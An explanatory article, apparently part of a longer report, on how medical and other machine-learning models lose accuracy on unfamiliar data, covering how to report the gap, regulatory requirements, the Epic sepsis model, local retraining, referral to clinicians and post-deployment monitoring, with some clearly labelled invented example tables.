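Additional training can show whether a shifted task is feasible. Retraining π0.5 on five types of shift, with ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, raised its average success on other tasks with the same types of shift from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the path, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so those tasks were already feasible and most of the earlier loss came from unfamiliarity. With a changed camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. That shift may be harder to learn, or it may have made the task harder.

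### Has broad training made the distinction obsolete?

One could argue that no data falls outside the distribution of a model trained on nearly everything, so developers should keep adding data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues observe that research on unseen domains mostly stopped once such models appeared. Some evidence supports this view in practice. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared models on five kinds of language task. Smaller models trained for the task did better on ID data, while large language models that saw only a few examples in the prompt did better on OOD data. In the CLIP experiment, a modest share of drawings was enough to close the gap.

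A deficit on unfamiliar tasks can disappear quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Because the same model scored 30 points lower on the standard setup, a low score can partly reflect the software around the model. It is unclear from these scores whether models have become better at unfamiliar tasks in general or whether their training now includes tasks like these.

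The experiments with controlled training data support the view that broad training moves the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs without removing it. CLIP was poor at drawings until its training data included them, and π0.5 usually failed at obstacles until it had practised with them. Building a narrower system on top of a broadly trained model can also create a new boundary, as it did with Fomin's malicious-prompt classifiers.

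Very broad or undisclosed training data makes it harder to tell which inputs are out of distribution. A hospital that buys a model with undisclosed training data cannot look up whether the developer used images from the hospital's type of scanner, but it can still measure the model's accuracy on a labelled sample of its own cases.

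## Reporting the gap

Suppose a company offers a hospital a tumour classifier and writes that "the model is robust, with 91% average accuracy". The table gives invented results consistent with that figure. The company trained the classifier on images from hospitals A, B and C, then tested it on 400 new patients from each of eight hospitals. Half the patients in each sample had a tumour.

| Hospital | In the training data? | Scanner | Accuracy (%) | Tumours found (%) | Mean confidence (%) |
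|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | X | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| B | yes | X | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| C | yes | Y | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| D | no | X | 93 | 91 | 95 |
| E | no | Y | 92 | 90 | 95 |
| F | no | X | 91 | 89 | 94 |
| G | no | Y | 89 | 86 | 94 |
| H | no | Z | 75 | 54 | 92 |

The 91% combines results from three hospitals that supplied training data and five that did not. ID accuracy is 96% and OOD accuracy is 88%, a gap of 8 points. At hospital H, which also has a type of scanner absent from training, accuracy is 75% and the model misses 46% of the tumours. Based on the company's sentence, staff at H would expect 9 mistakes per 100 patients, but the model would make 25.

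### What averages hide

The 88% is an unweighted average across the five new hospitals. It would fall to 83% if hospital H treated half of the patients at these hospitals and the other four treated equal shares of the rest.

The average can also rise while the worst result falls. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 2 points at D, E, F and G but lowers it by 6 points at H, to 69%. Average OOD accuracy rises from 88.0% to 88.4%, so a company that published only averages could present the update as an improvement.

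Publishing the lowest score as well would prevent this, but the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If 20 hospitals all had a true accuracy of 88% and each tested 100 patients, the lowest score would typically be about 82%. A worst-domain score therefore needs its own margin of error. For H the margin is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain a score 13 points below the average. (Even a single hospital's score is an average, and it can hide groups of patients, as the chest X-ray subsets showed.)

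### How the measure changes the impression

A fall in accuracy from 99% to 95% and a fall from 80% to 76% are both gaps of 4 points, but they differ on other measures.

| Measure | 99% to 95% | 80% to 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 4 | 4 |
| Additional mistakes per 1,000 cases | 40 | 40 |
| Errors multiplied by | 5 | 1.2 |
| Share of accuracy lost (%) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of the lead over guessing lost, with two equally common classes (%) | 8 | 13 |

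The fall from 99% looks far worse by the error ratio and somewhat milder by the last two measures. Which measure matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients will get a wrong result needs the figure of 40 per 1,000. If one employee could just keep up with correcting the model's mistakes before accuracy fell, the ratio matters more, because the hospital would now need five employees in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

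The ratio of OOD to ID error is unreliable when the ID test produced few errors. Ten errors in 1,000 ID cases give an error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the OOD error rate were exactly 5%, the true ratio could be between about 3 and 10. A ratio can also sound alarming when accuracy has barely changed. A drop in accuracy from 99.99% to 99.95% also multiplies the error rate by five, but it adds only four errors per 10,000 cases.

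Readers who have both accuracies can calculate any of these measures. From the gap alone they can calculate only the additional mistakes.

Label shift can also make a gap look smaller. At H the model correctly classifies 54% of patients with a tumour and 96% of those without one. If 5% of patients had a tumour, accuracy would be 0.05 × 54 + 0.95 × 96 = 93.9% at H and 96.9% at the training hospitals, while a program that called everyone healthy would score 95%. The gap between H and the training hospitals would shrink from 21 points to 3, although the model would still miss 46% of the tumours at H.

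Comparisons between groups of people have the same problem. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined UCI Adult, a dataset that researchers often use to test whether income predictions are fair. A standard model was more accurate for Black people and for women than for the population as a whole. In the dataset, a smaller share of each group has a high income, so predicting a low income is correct more often for them.

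### What a complete report contains

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies, as well as the gap | A gap of 4 points can mean five times as many errors or 1.2 times as many |
| The ID setting | For the wheat photographs, one setting gave a gap of 25.9 points and another gave 13.7 |
| How the team chose the shifted data | For the tumour patches in WILDS, one new hospital gave a gap of 22.9 points and another gave 8.3 |
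| Results for every domain, including the worst | An average of 91% can include a hospital at 75% |
| The number of domains and training runs, with intervals | A few hospitals leave the next one very uncertain, and retraining can change the results |
| How the team selected the model | A hospital that helped to choose the settings is no longer new to the model |
| Calibration on both distributions | Staff who rely on the model's confidence may miss errors at a new site |
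| Conditions that nobody has tested | Readers may otherwise assume that the results cover them |

The choice of shifted data can determine whether a gap appears. Miller rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no evidence that years of reuse had inflated models' scores. But a broad range of models scored much lower on three more test sets built the same way from other kinds of text. If a developer reports only that a model "was tested on newly collected questions", readers can't tell which of the four test sets was used.

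Which training runs to report depends on the claim. A paper about a training method should give the average and spread over several runs, because a single run may do unusually well by chance. A hospital buying a particular model needs the results for that model. Results from the other runs are still useful to the hospital because they show how much accuracy might change when the vendor retrains the model.

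A list of untested conditions cannot be complete. The most useful entries are those buyers are likely to encounter, such as other scanners, younger patients or a much lower share of patients with tumours.

### The statement rewritten

With a few more invented details, the company's sentence could become:

> On 1,200 held-out patients from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, the classifier was right 96% of the time (margin of error 1.1 points). On 2,000 patients from five other hospitals it was right 88% of the time, a gap of 8 points and three times the error rate. Accuracy at the five was 93%, 92%, 91%, 89% and 75%. The 75% is from hospital H, the only one with scanner Z, where the classifier missed 46% of tumours (margin 7 points). Accuracy at another hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 98%. Mean confidence was 1 point above accuracy at the training hospitals,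 6 points above it at the other five and 17 points above it at H. The company chose the settings by leaving out each training hospital in turn, and tested the final model once at the other five. Those five are the hospitals that agreed to share images, not a random sample. Four more training runs with the same settings averaged between 85% and 89% at the five hospitals, and scored between 62% and 79% at H. Half the patients had a tumour, far more than in routine screening. Nobody has tested the classifier on children or on scanners other than X, Y and Z.

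The range from 58% to 98% is a prediction interval calculated on the log-odds scale, as in the section on measuring the gap. The statement no longer uses the word "robust." It mentions H's scanner but does not identify it as the cause, because with only one such hospital the company cannot separate the scanner's effect from the effect of anything else unusual about H. A hospital with scanner X has some reason for optimism, but one with scanner Z has good reason to test the model before using it.

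### What guidelines and laws ask for

Few developers have to publish a statement like this. Of four widely discussed standards, the one that most directly calls for results from new sites is a nonbinding draft.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany models and describe their intended use, data and performance. The cards break performance down by factors such as groups of people, instruments and environments. Mitchell and colleagues encourage developers to test in difficult conditions as well as typical ones. But model cards are voluntary, and a developer can publish one without any results on shifted data.

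TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a checklist of 27 items for published studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Researchers who test a model on data from elsewhere should describe how those data differ from the development data, give confidence intervals and report results for important subgroups. If they examined how performance varies between hospitals, they should report that too. The guideline covers reporting and does not require external validation, so a study that tests a model only on patients like those in its training data can still follow every item that applies to it.

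The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, it recommends testing performance on data from different sites than those that supplied the training data, which amounts to asking for an OOD score. MedTech Dive adds that developers should describe each dataset's size and limitations, and explain how they ensured that results generalize across patient populations and clinical sites. According to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the draft recommends that device labelling describe the validation data, performance measures and known limitations. The draft also contains an example model card.

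These are recommendations in a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and they would not be binding even in final guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

The EU AI Act is binding but less specific. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy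 and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. These articles do not explicitly require a score on shifted data, and neither does Annex IV, which lists the technical documents that providers must prepare.

The company in the example knows that accuracy was much lower at the one hospital with scanner Z, so it would probably have to disclose this. A competitor that had never tried scanner Z would have no such result to disclose, though a regulator could argue that a different scanner is a foreseeable circumstance. Article 10 narrows this loophole by requiring test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the setting in which people will use it, as far as that purpose requires. A company that sells to hospitals all over Europe would find it hard to defend test data from only three of them. But the article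 does not require test sites to differ from training sites, so the company in the example could randomly split the data from all eight hospitals and report a single high accuracy.

It is also unclear how far the robustness requirement covers distribution shift. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* refers to resilience against errors, inconsistencies and faults, but images from an unfamiliar, working scanner are not obviously any of these. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions. The Act leaves the details of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

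None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is such systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

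### Why a complete checklist may not be enough

A report could contain every item in the checklist and still not justify what an institution does with the model. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that regulators should therefore ask whether the evidence supports the particular claim behind a decision. They divide this into three questions:

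- Does the output mean what the institution says it means (construct validity)?
- Does the evidence support the claimed relationship in the setting studied (internal validity)?
- Does that evidence carry over to the people, period and working conditions in which the institution will use the system (external validity)?

OOD accuracy bears mainly on the last question. In one of their examples, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model did well on people hired in the past, but the data leaves out people the employer turned down, so its accuracy for applicants in general is unknown. This is a distribution shift problem, and better data might solve it. But managers also interpret a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even perfect accuracy on every applicant would not justify that, because people also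 leave over bad working conditions or for better offers. Perfect accuracy also would not show that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment.

Mukundan and colleagues doubt that a chatbot's average benchmark score can guarantee anything about its use unless someone can justify the link between the test questions and what users will ask. They cite a 2026 experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources. Some users left out information, and the models misinterpreted what others wrote, problems that even a complete table of model accuracies would not have shown.

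Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim. The institution using the model states the claim, the evidence, the population and setting it covers, and the changes that would require new tests, such as a new model version or patient population. It also names who can suspend the system. The developer supplies evidence about the model's capabilities and limits, and the institution has to show that this evidence applies locally. Mukundan and colleagues want an assessor to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim and the harm that errors could do, and they reject any universal accuracy threshold. They also warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

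This is a fair criticism of any checklist, including the one above. The company's rewritten statement has all eight items, but a hospital whose scanner is not X, Y or Z would still have no evidence that the results apply to it. The proposal's weakness is that two assessors could read the same statement and disagree about whether five hospitals are enough. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether assessors would agree or whether decisions would improve.

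## Deciding whether to deploy

If a hospital doesn't deploy a diagnostic model, its patients still get a diagnosis, usually from a person. The decision therefore depends on how accurate the model would be in use compared with the existing procedure.

Suppose a pathology service receives slides from many hospitals, and a share *s* of the slides come from hospitals unlike those in the training data. Then

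expected accuracy = (1 − *s*) × ID accuracy + *s* × OOD accuracy.

With the tumour classifier's scores of 93.2% and 70.3%, every additional 10% of unfamiliar slides costs about 2.3 points. If the service's pathologists are right 88% of the time (an assumed figure), the model matches them when

93.2 − 22.9*s* = 88, so *s* = 5.2 / 22.9 ≈ 0.227.

The model is more accurate than the alternative only if fewer than about 23% of the slides are unfamiliar. Its accuracy is 90.9% if 10% are unfamiliar and 84.0% if 40% are. At a single new hospital, every slide is unfamiliar, and the model's accuracy is almost 18 percentage points lower than the alternative's.

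The break-even point is sensitive to all three accuracies. If the pathologists are right 90% of the time, it falls to 14%, and if they are right 85% of the time, it rises to 36%. The 70.3% comes from a hospital with unusually distinctive slides. Using the 84.9% from the other unseen hospital instead would raise the break-even point to 63% unfamiliar slides. A team should therefore repeat the calculation across the range of values it considers plausible.

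The gap alone can't determine whether to deploy a model. A model that falls from 95% to 75%, a gap of 20 points, would still be an improvement at a clinic without specialists where staff are right 65% of the time. At a hospital whose specialists are right 96% of the time, a model with a gap of only 3 points would make things worse if it fell from 97% to 94%. The gap does show how much the decision depends on *s*, the share of unfamiliar cases. With a gap of 3 points, a wrong guess about *s* can change the expected accuracy by at most 3 points.

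### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy gives a missed tumour and a false alarm equal weight. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a tumour, and the hospital considers one missed tumour as harmful as ten false alarms. The table compares the pathologists with the model at two cut-offs, assuming 10% of cases are unfamiliar. The split between the two kinds of error is invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Missed tumours | False alarms | Accuracy (%) | Total harm, in false alarms |
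|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | 15 | 105 | 88.0 | 255 |
| Model, usual cut-off | 40 | 51 | 90.9 | 451 |
| Model, lower cut-off | 12 | 120 | 86.8 | 240 |

At the usual cut-off, the model is more accurate than the pathologists but does much more harm. It would be the better choice only if a missed tumour were less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. With a lower cut-off, the model makes more mistakes but does slightly less harm than the pathologists.

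*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* shows the same problem in a comparison of several products tested in India. The products screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The most accurate one was right 88.4% of the time. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, was 96.0%, but its sensitivity was only 68.3%, so it missed nearly a third of the people with the disease. Across the products, sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%.

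### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure of a deployed medical model is Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018 to warn doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%).

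The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 cases it flagged, only 183 patients had not received antibiotics promptly. For every 38 hospital stays with an alert, then, there was one patient whom the alert might have helped. A model with a higher AUC could have been just as unhelpful if it mostly flagged patients whom doctors were already treating.

Part of the shortfall came from a difference in definitions. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on an imprecise definition of sepsis based on billing codes alone. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on the same patients under three standard definitions and got AUCs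 of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Definitions alone are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own records. To make the systems comparable, the researchers set the cut-off score at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

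| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score | Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | Sepsis cases left out of the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 | 30.1 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26 | 15.4 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25 | 9.8 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20 | 20.0 |

The second version beat the first at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But a hospital could not have copied its cut-off from another, since the one that found 60% of cases was 35 at MetroHealth and 14 at Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

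Even with the better model, most alerts were false. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

### Radiology and eye screening

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that tested radiology models on outside data. Of the 86 models, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data than on internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 models and by at least 0.10 for 21. According to Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, only about four models improved by 0.05 or more. If moving to new data made no difference, chance should have produced roughly as many large gains as large losses.

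A hospital can't tell from the review which models will lose accuracy, because no study characteristic was associated with the size of the drop. The outside datasets tended to be much smaller than the development datasets, and only three studies had collected any data prospectively. Researchers may also have left poor outside results unpublished, in which case the typical drop is larger than the review's estimate.

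A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, is more encouraging about AUC, which was at least 0.90 on most outside data. But specificity and calibration were often worse on outside data, and none of the studies had tested a model prospectively in live clinical use. Other fields have even less evidence. *From assistant to collaborator* found that 26.5% of 83 studies of AI for end-stage kidney disease included a test on outside data.

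Some models remain accurate after deployment. Brant, Singh and colleagues audited a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). They drew random samples of photographs from the system about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, and three US eye specialists graded each photograph. On 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, the system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%.

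This is strong performance in real use, but the audit included only photographs on which all three specialists agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases, and several of the auditors worked for Google or its sister company Verily. The model's training data also included photographs from Indian hospitals, so the result is better evidence for training a model on data like those it will be used on than for transfer to an unfamiliar country.

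### Training on local data

When a model is not good enough at a new site, the most direct remedy is to train it on labelled data from that site. The second Epic model performed better than the first after local fine-tuning, but it was also a different kind of model, so the comparison does not show how much the local data contributed. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how the second model would have performed without fine-tuning.

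Clearer evidence comes from experiments, in which local data raised scores considerably for the wheat photographs and for one of the datasets in Fomin's study. In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The table shows the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) and of the best of eight specialised methods on domains left out of training. The last column shows the accuracy of models trained on the new domain itself.

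| Task | ERM (%) | Best specialised method (%) | Trained on the new domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, from video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Positive or negative opinions, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

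A model with data from the same operating conditions finds almost all of the motor faults, so they are not inherently hard to recognise. Local data would recover nearly 30 points for motor faults and about 10 points for opinions.

The drawback of retraining is the amount of data it requires. Dutta and colleagues trained their sepsis model on about 250,000 patient encounters, which a small hospital would take years to accumulate. Retraining also produces a new model, which needs a new test.

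### Robust training methods

Specialised training methods are designed to reduce the drop in accuracy without any data from the new site, but their record is mixed. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of them clearly beat carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and results on the WILDS benchmark gave similarly little reason to prefer them.

Dong and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2026, calling the gains over ERM marginal and noting that no method was best in every case. MBCD, for example, came first on the kitchen videos with sound but last on the motor faults, where it did slightly worse than ERM. The "best specialised method" column above is also likely to overstate the gain a team would get, because the team would have to choose a method before seeing these results.

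A team needs a method that reliably beats ERM, not one that always comes first. A method called MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by margins ranging from 1.0 point for opinions to 8.3 points for motor faults. This is better than the summary suggests, but it still leaves most of the accuracy gap between ERM and a locally trained model. On motor faults, MOOSA closed about 28% of that gap.

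Methods that target a known shortcut have an easier task. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of them under difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes an image just enough to flip the model's answer and adds such altered images to the training data. (Bender helped to develop this method, so an independent comparison would be welcome.)

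The study also shows why such methods are hard to use. Most of them require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Labelling the images by hand is often infeasible, and the automated tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble with complex features and very small groups. To choose good settings, a team also needs validation cases in which the shortcut misleads the model, and these are the cases it has fewest of. If 1,000 validation images include ten such cases, one more error lowers accuracy on that group by 10 percentage points.

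### Narrower use and referral to people

A team can also exclude cases that the model handles badly. If the invented company in the previous section excluded scanner Z, the model's average accuracy at new hospitals would rise from 88% to 91%, but patients examined with scanner Z would need a diagnosis from someone else.

The second Epic model has a restriction of this kind. Its scores vary too much during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring them. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases began in that window. A cut-off that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects only 0.699 × 60% ≈ 42% of all cases. A hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy after this exclusion would overestimate how many patients the model can help.

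Restrictions work best when the software can detect the excluded cases and pass them to a person. At the pathology service's break-even point, 22.7% of slides are unfamiliar. If pathologists read all of those and the model classifies the rest, accuracy rises from 88% to 0.773 × 93.2 + 0.227 × 88 ≈ 92.0%. Even if the software detects only half of the unfamiliar slides, accuracy is 90.0%. Both figures assume that the software sends no familiar slides to the pathologists, and that pathologists are as accurate on unfamiliar slides as on others.

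The retinopathy system in India shows how referral can protect patients from a model's errors. It refers everyone whose photograph it cannot grade or in whom it sees at least moderate disease. It graded four severe cases as only moderate, but those patients still met the criteria for referral. In the audit, no patient with severe disease would have gone without one. (With 146 severe cases in the sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.)

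This protection increases the number of referrals. The system could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the specialists. These and the cases it graded as moderate or worse brought referrals to at least 36% of the sample, although only 3.7% of the photographs that the specialists could grade showed severe disease. A hospital with few specialists might not be able to see everyone referred.

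Referral also depends on people correcting the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns of automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right. A team should therefore measure how accurate staff are when they use the model, since their accuracy can be lower than the calculation above suggests.

### Staged release and monitoring

Before a model influences any decisions, a hospital can run it and record its predictions without showing them to staff. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as a step between tests on old records and clinical use.

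Dutta and colleagues did this with a locally trained version of Epic's second sepsis model at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, from March to August 2024. The model scored patients every 15 minutes across 198,494 encounters. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it. At one cut-off, it flagged 82% of the sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

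Before the model had affected any patients, the hospitals learned that its detailed results were less favourable than the average. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Sepsis was very rare among those patients, and the model could rank most of them low. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would matter more. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that they already suspect sepsis.

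After a silent test, a hospital can release the model in one department and extend its use if the results hold. Monitoring has to continue, because the data can change even if the model doesn't. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody retrained them or changed their cut-offs. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme.

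| Model predicts | AUC before release | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

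In the first six months, the AUC of the first two models hardly changed, but their calibration was already getting worse. By the later period, a predicted risk of 80% from the intensive-care model meant an actual risk of about 65%, assuming the slope and intercept Kopanitsa reports come from one fitted line. A hospital that acts when the risk passes a fixed level would then be treating the wrong number of patients, even though the model still ranked them fairly well. The model that uses scans instead lost 0.03 of AUC in the first six months, with only a small change in calibration.

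Kopanitsa also looked for early warning signs. Calibration tended to get worse as more of a model's expected inputs were missing when it made a prediction, for example because a laboratory result had not yet arrived. This association was much stronger than the one with changes in patients' demographics, though it does not prove that missing data caused the decline. Missing inputs are a practical warning sign because a hospital can count them immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses in the specialist clinics took two to eight weeks.

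Not every model declines this fast. Dutta and colleagues checked AUC every week and found no drift, but their test lasted less than six months. Most of the AUC loss in Kopanitsa's data came later than that.

Regular labelled samples are still necessary, and they have to be large enough to detect a drop in performance. The retinopathy audit found 146 severe cases in about four and a half years, or roughly eight per quarter. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, a quarter's eight cases would still include at most one miss about two-thirds of the time. The auditors could detect such a drop sooner by combining several quarters or by sampling more photographs likely to show severe disease.

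Monitoring is also harder once people act on the predictions. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts those orders, it can be counted as correct because of them. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's release, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

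A warning sign is useful only if someone has to respond to it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable monitoring framework, and recommends naming who is responsible and setting "stop rules" in advance. For the pathology service, a stop rule could be to suspend the model if its accuracy on a quarterly sample is clearly below the pathologists' 88%.

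### Proof across sites or repeated local tests?

Researchers disagree about whether a medical model should have to be shown to work at several hospitals before anyone uses it. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that this requirement is often misplaced. He accepts it for models based on biology alone, such as one that estimates the risk of heart disease from physiological measurements. But a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital also depends on how the hospital admits, tests and discharges people, so Shah would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

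Shah thinks that forcing a model to behave the same way everywhere can make it mediocre everywhere, and that hospitals should instead share "recipes", the procedures and software with which each can train and test its own model. A 2023 letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, goes further and proposes recurring local validation instead.

Others consider tests at outside hospitals essential. *From Algorithm to Bedside* calls them the minimum bar for clinical credibility, but acknowledges that success at one site doesn't guarantee success at the next. *From bedside to bench* says they are necessary for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed. *Toward universal representations of the living* aims to make models transfer better by basing them on stable physiology instead of local habits.

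The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so one favourable outside test can't settle whether a model works. They want more validation studies to measure how much performance varies, followed by monitoring and updates. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* criticises journals that refuse any new model without an outside test, because that policy can encourage researchers to use whatever small, unrepresentative dataset they can get. If the development dataset is large and represents the intended patients, an immediate outside test may be unnecessary.

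Sepsis is a difficult case for Shah's distinction. It is a biological condition, but Shah lists it among the predictions that should not be expected to transfer, because the data reflect each hospital's routines. The wide range of results for Epic's first model fits this view. However, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* reports that Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University Hospital, also did well in four emergency departments of another health system, though it adds that such results are uncommon. Even with local fine-tuning, Epic's second model did not perform equally well everywhere.

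For a hospital's own decision, a well-designed local test is the better evidence because it directly measures accuracy at that hospital. But a model that relies on a local shortcut, such as a marker on one hospital's X-rays, will pass every local test until the hospital changes its routine. A test at other hospitals could reveal the problem sooner. A good local average can also hide poor accuracy for some groups of patients, as the chest X-ray subsets showed.

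Small hospitals may also have too few cases for a local test. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months. If each had half and the model found 82%, the margin of error on that figure would be about 10 points at each hospital. Under the strictest definition of sepsis, there were only 19 cases in total. Shared software would make the test cheaper but would not increase the number of cases.

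The strongest reason to keep requiring outside tests is that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues note. If developers no longer had to show results from other sites, many of those health systems would be using models that nobody had tested outside the data used to develop them.
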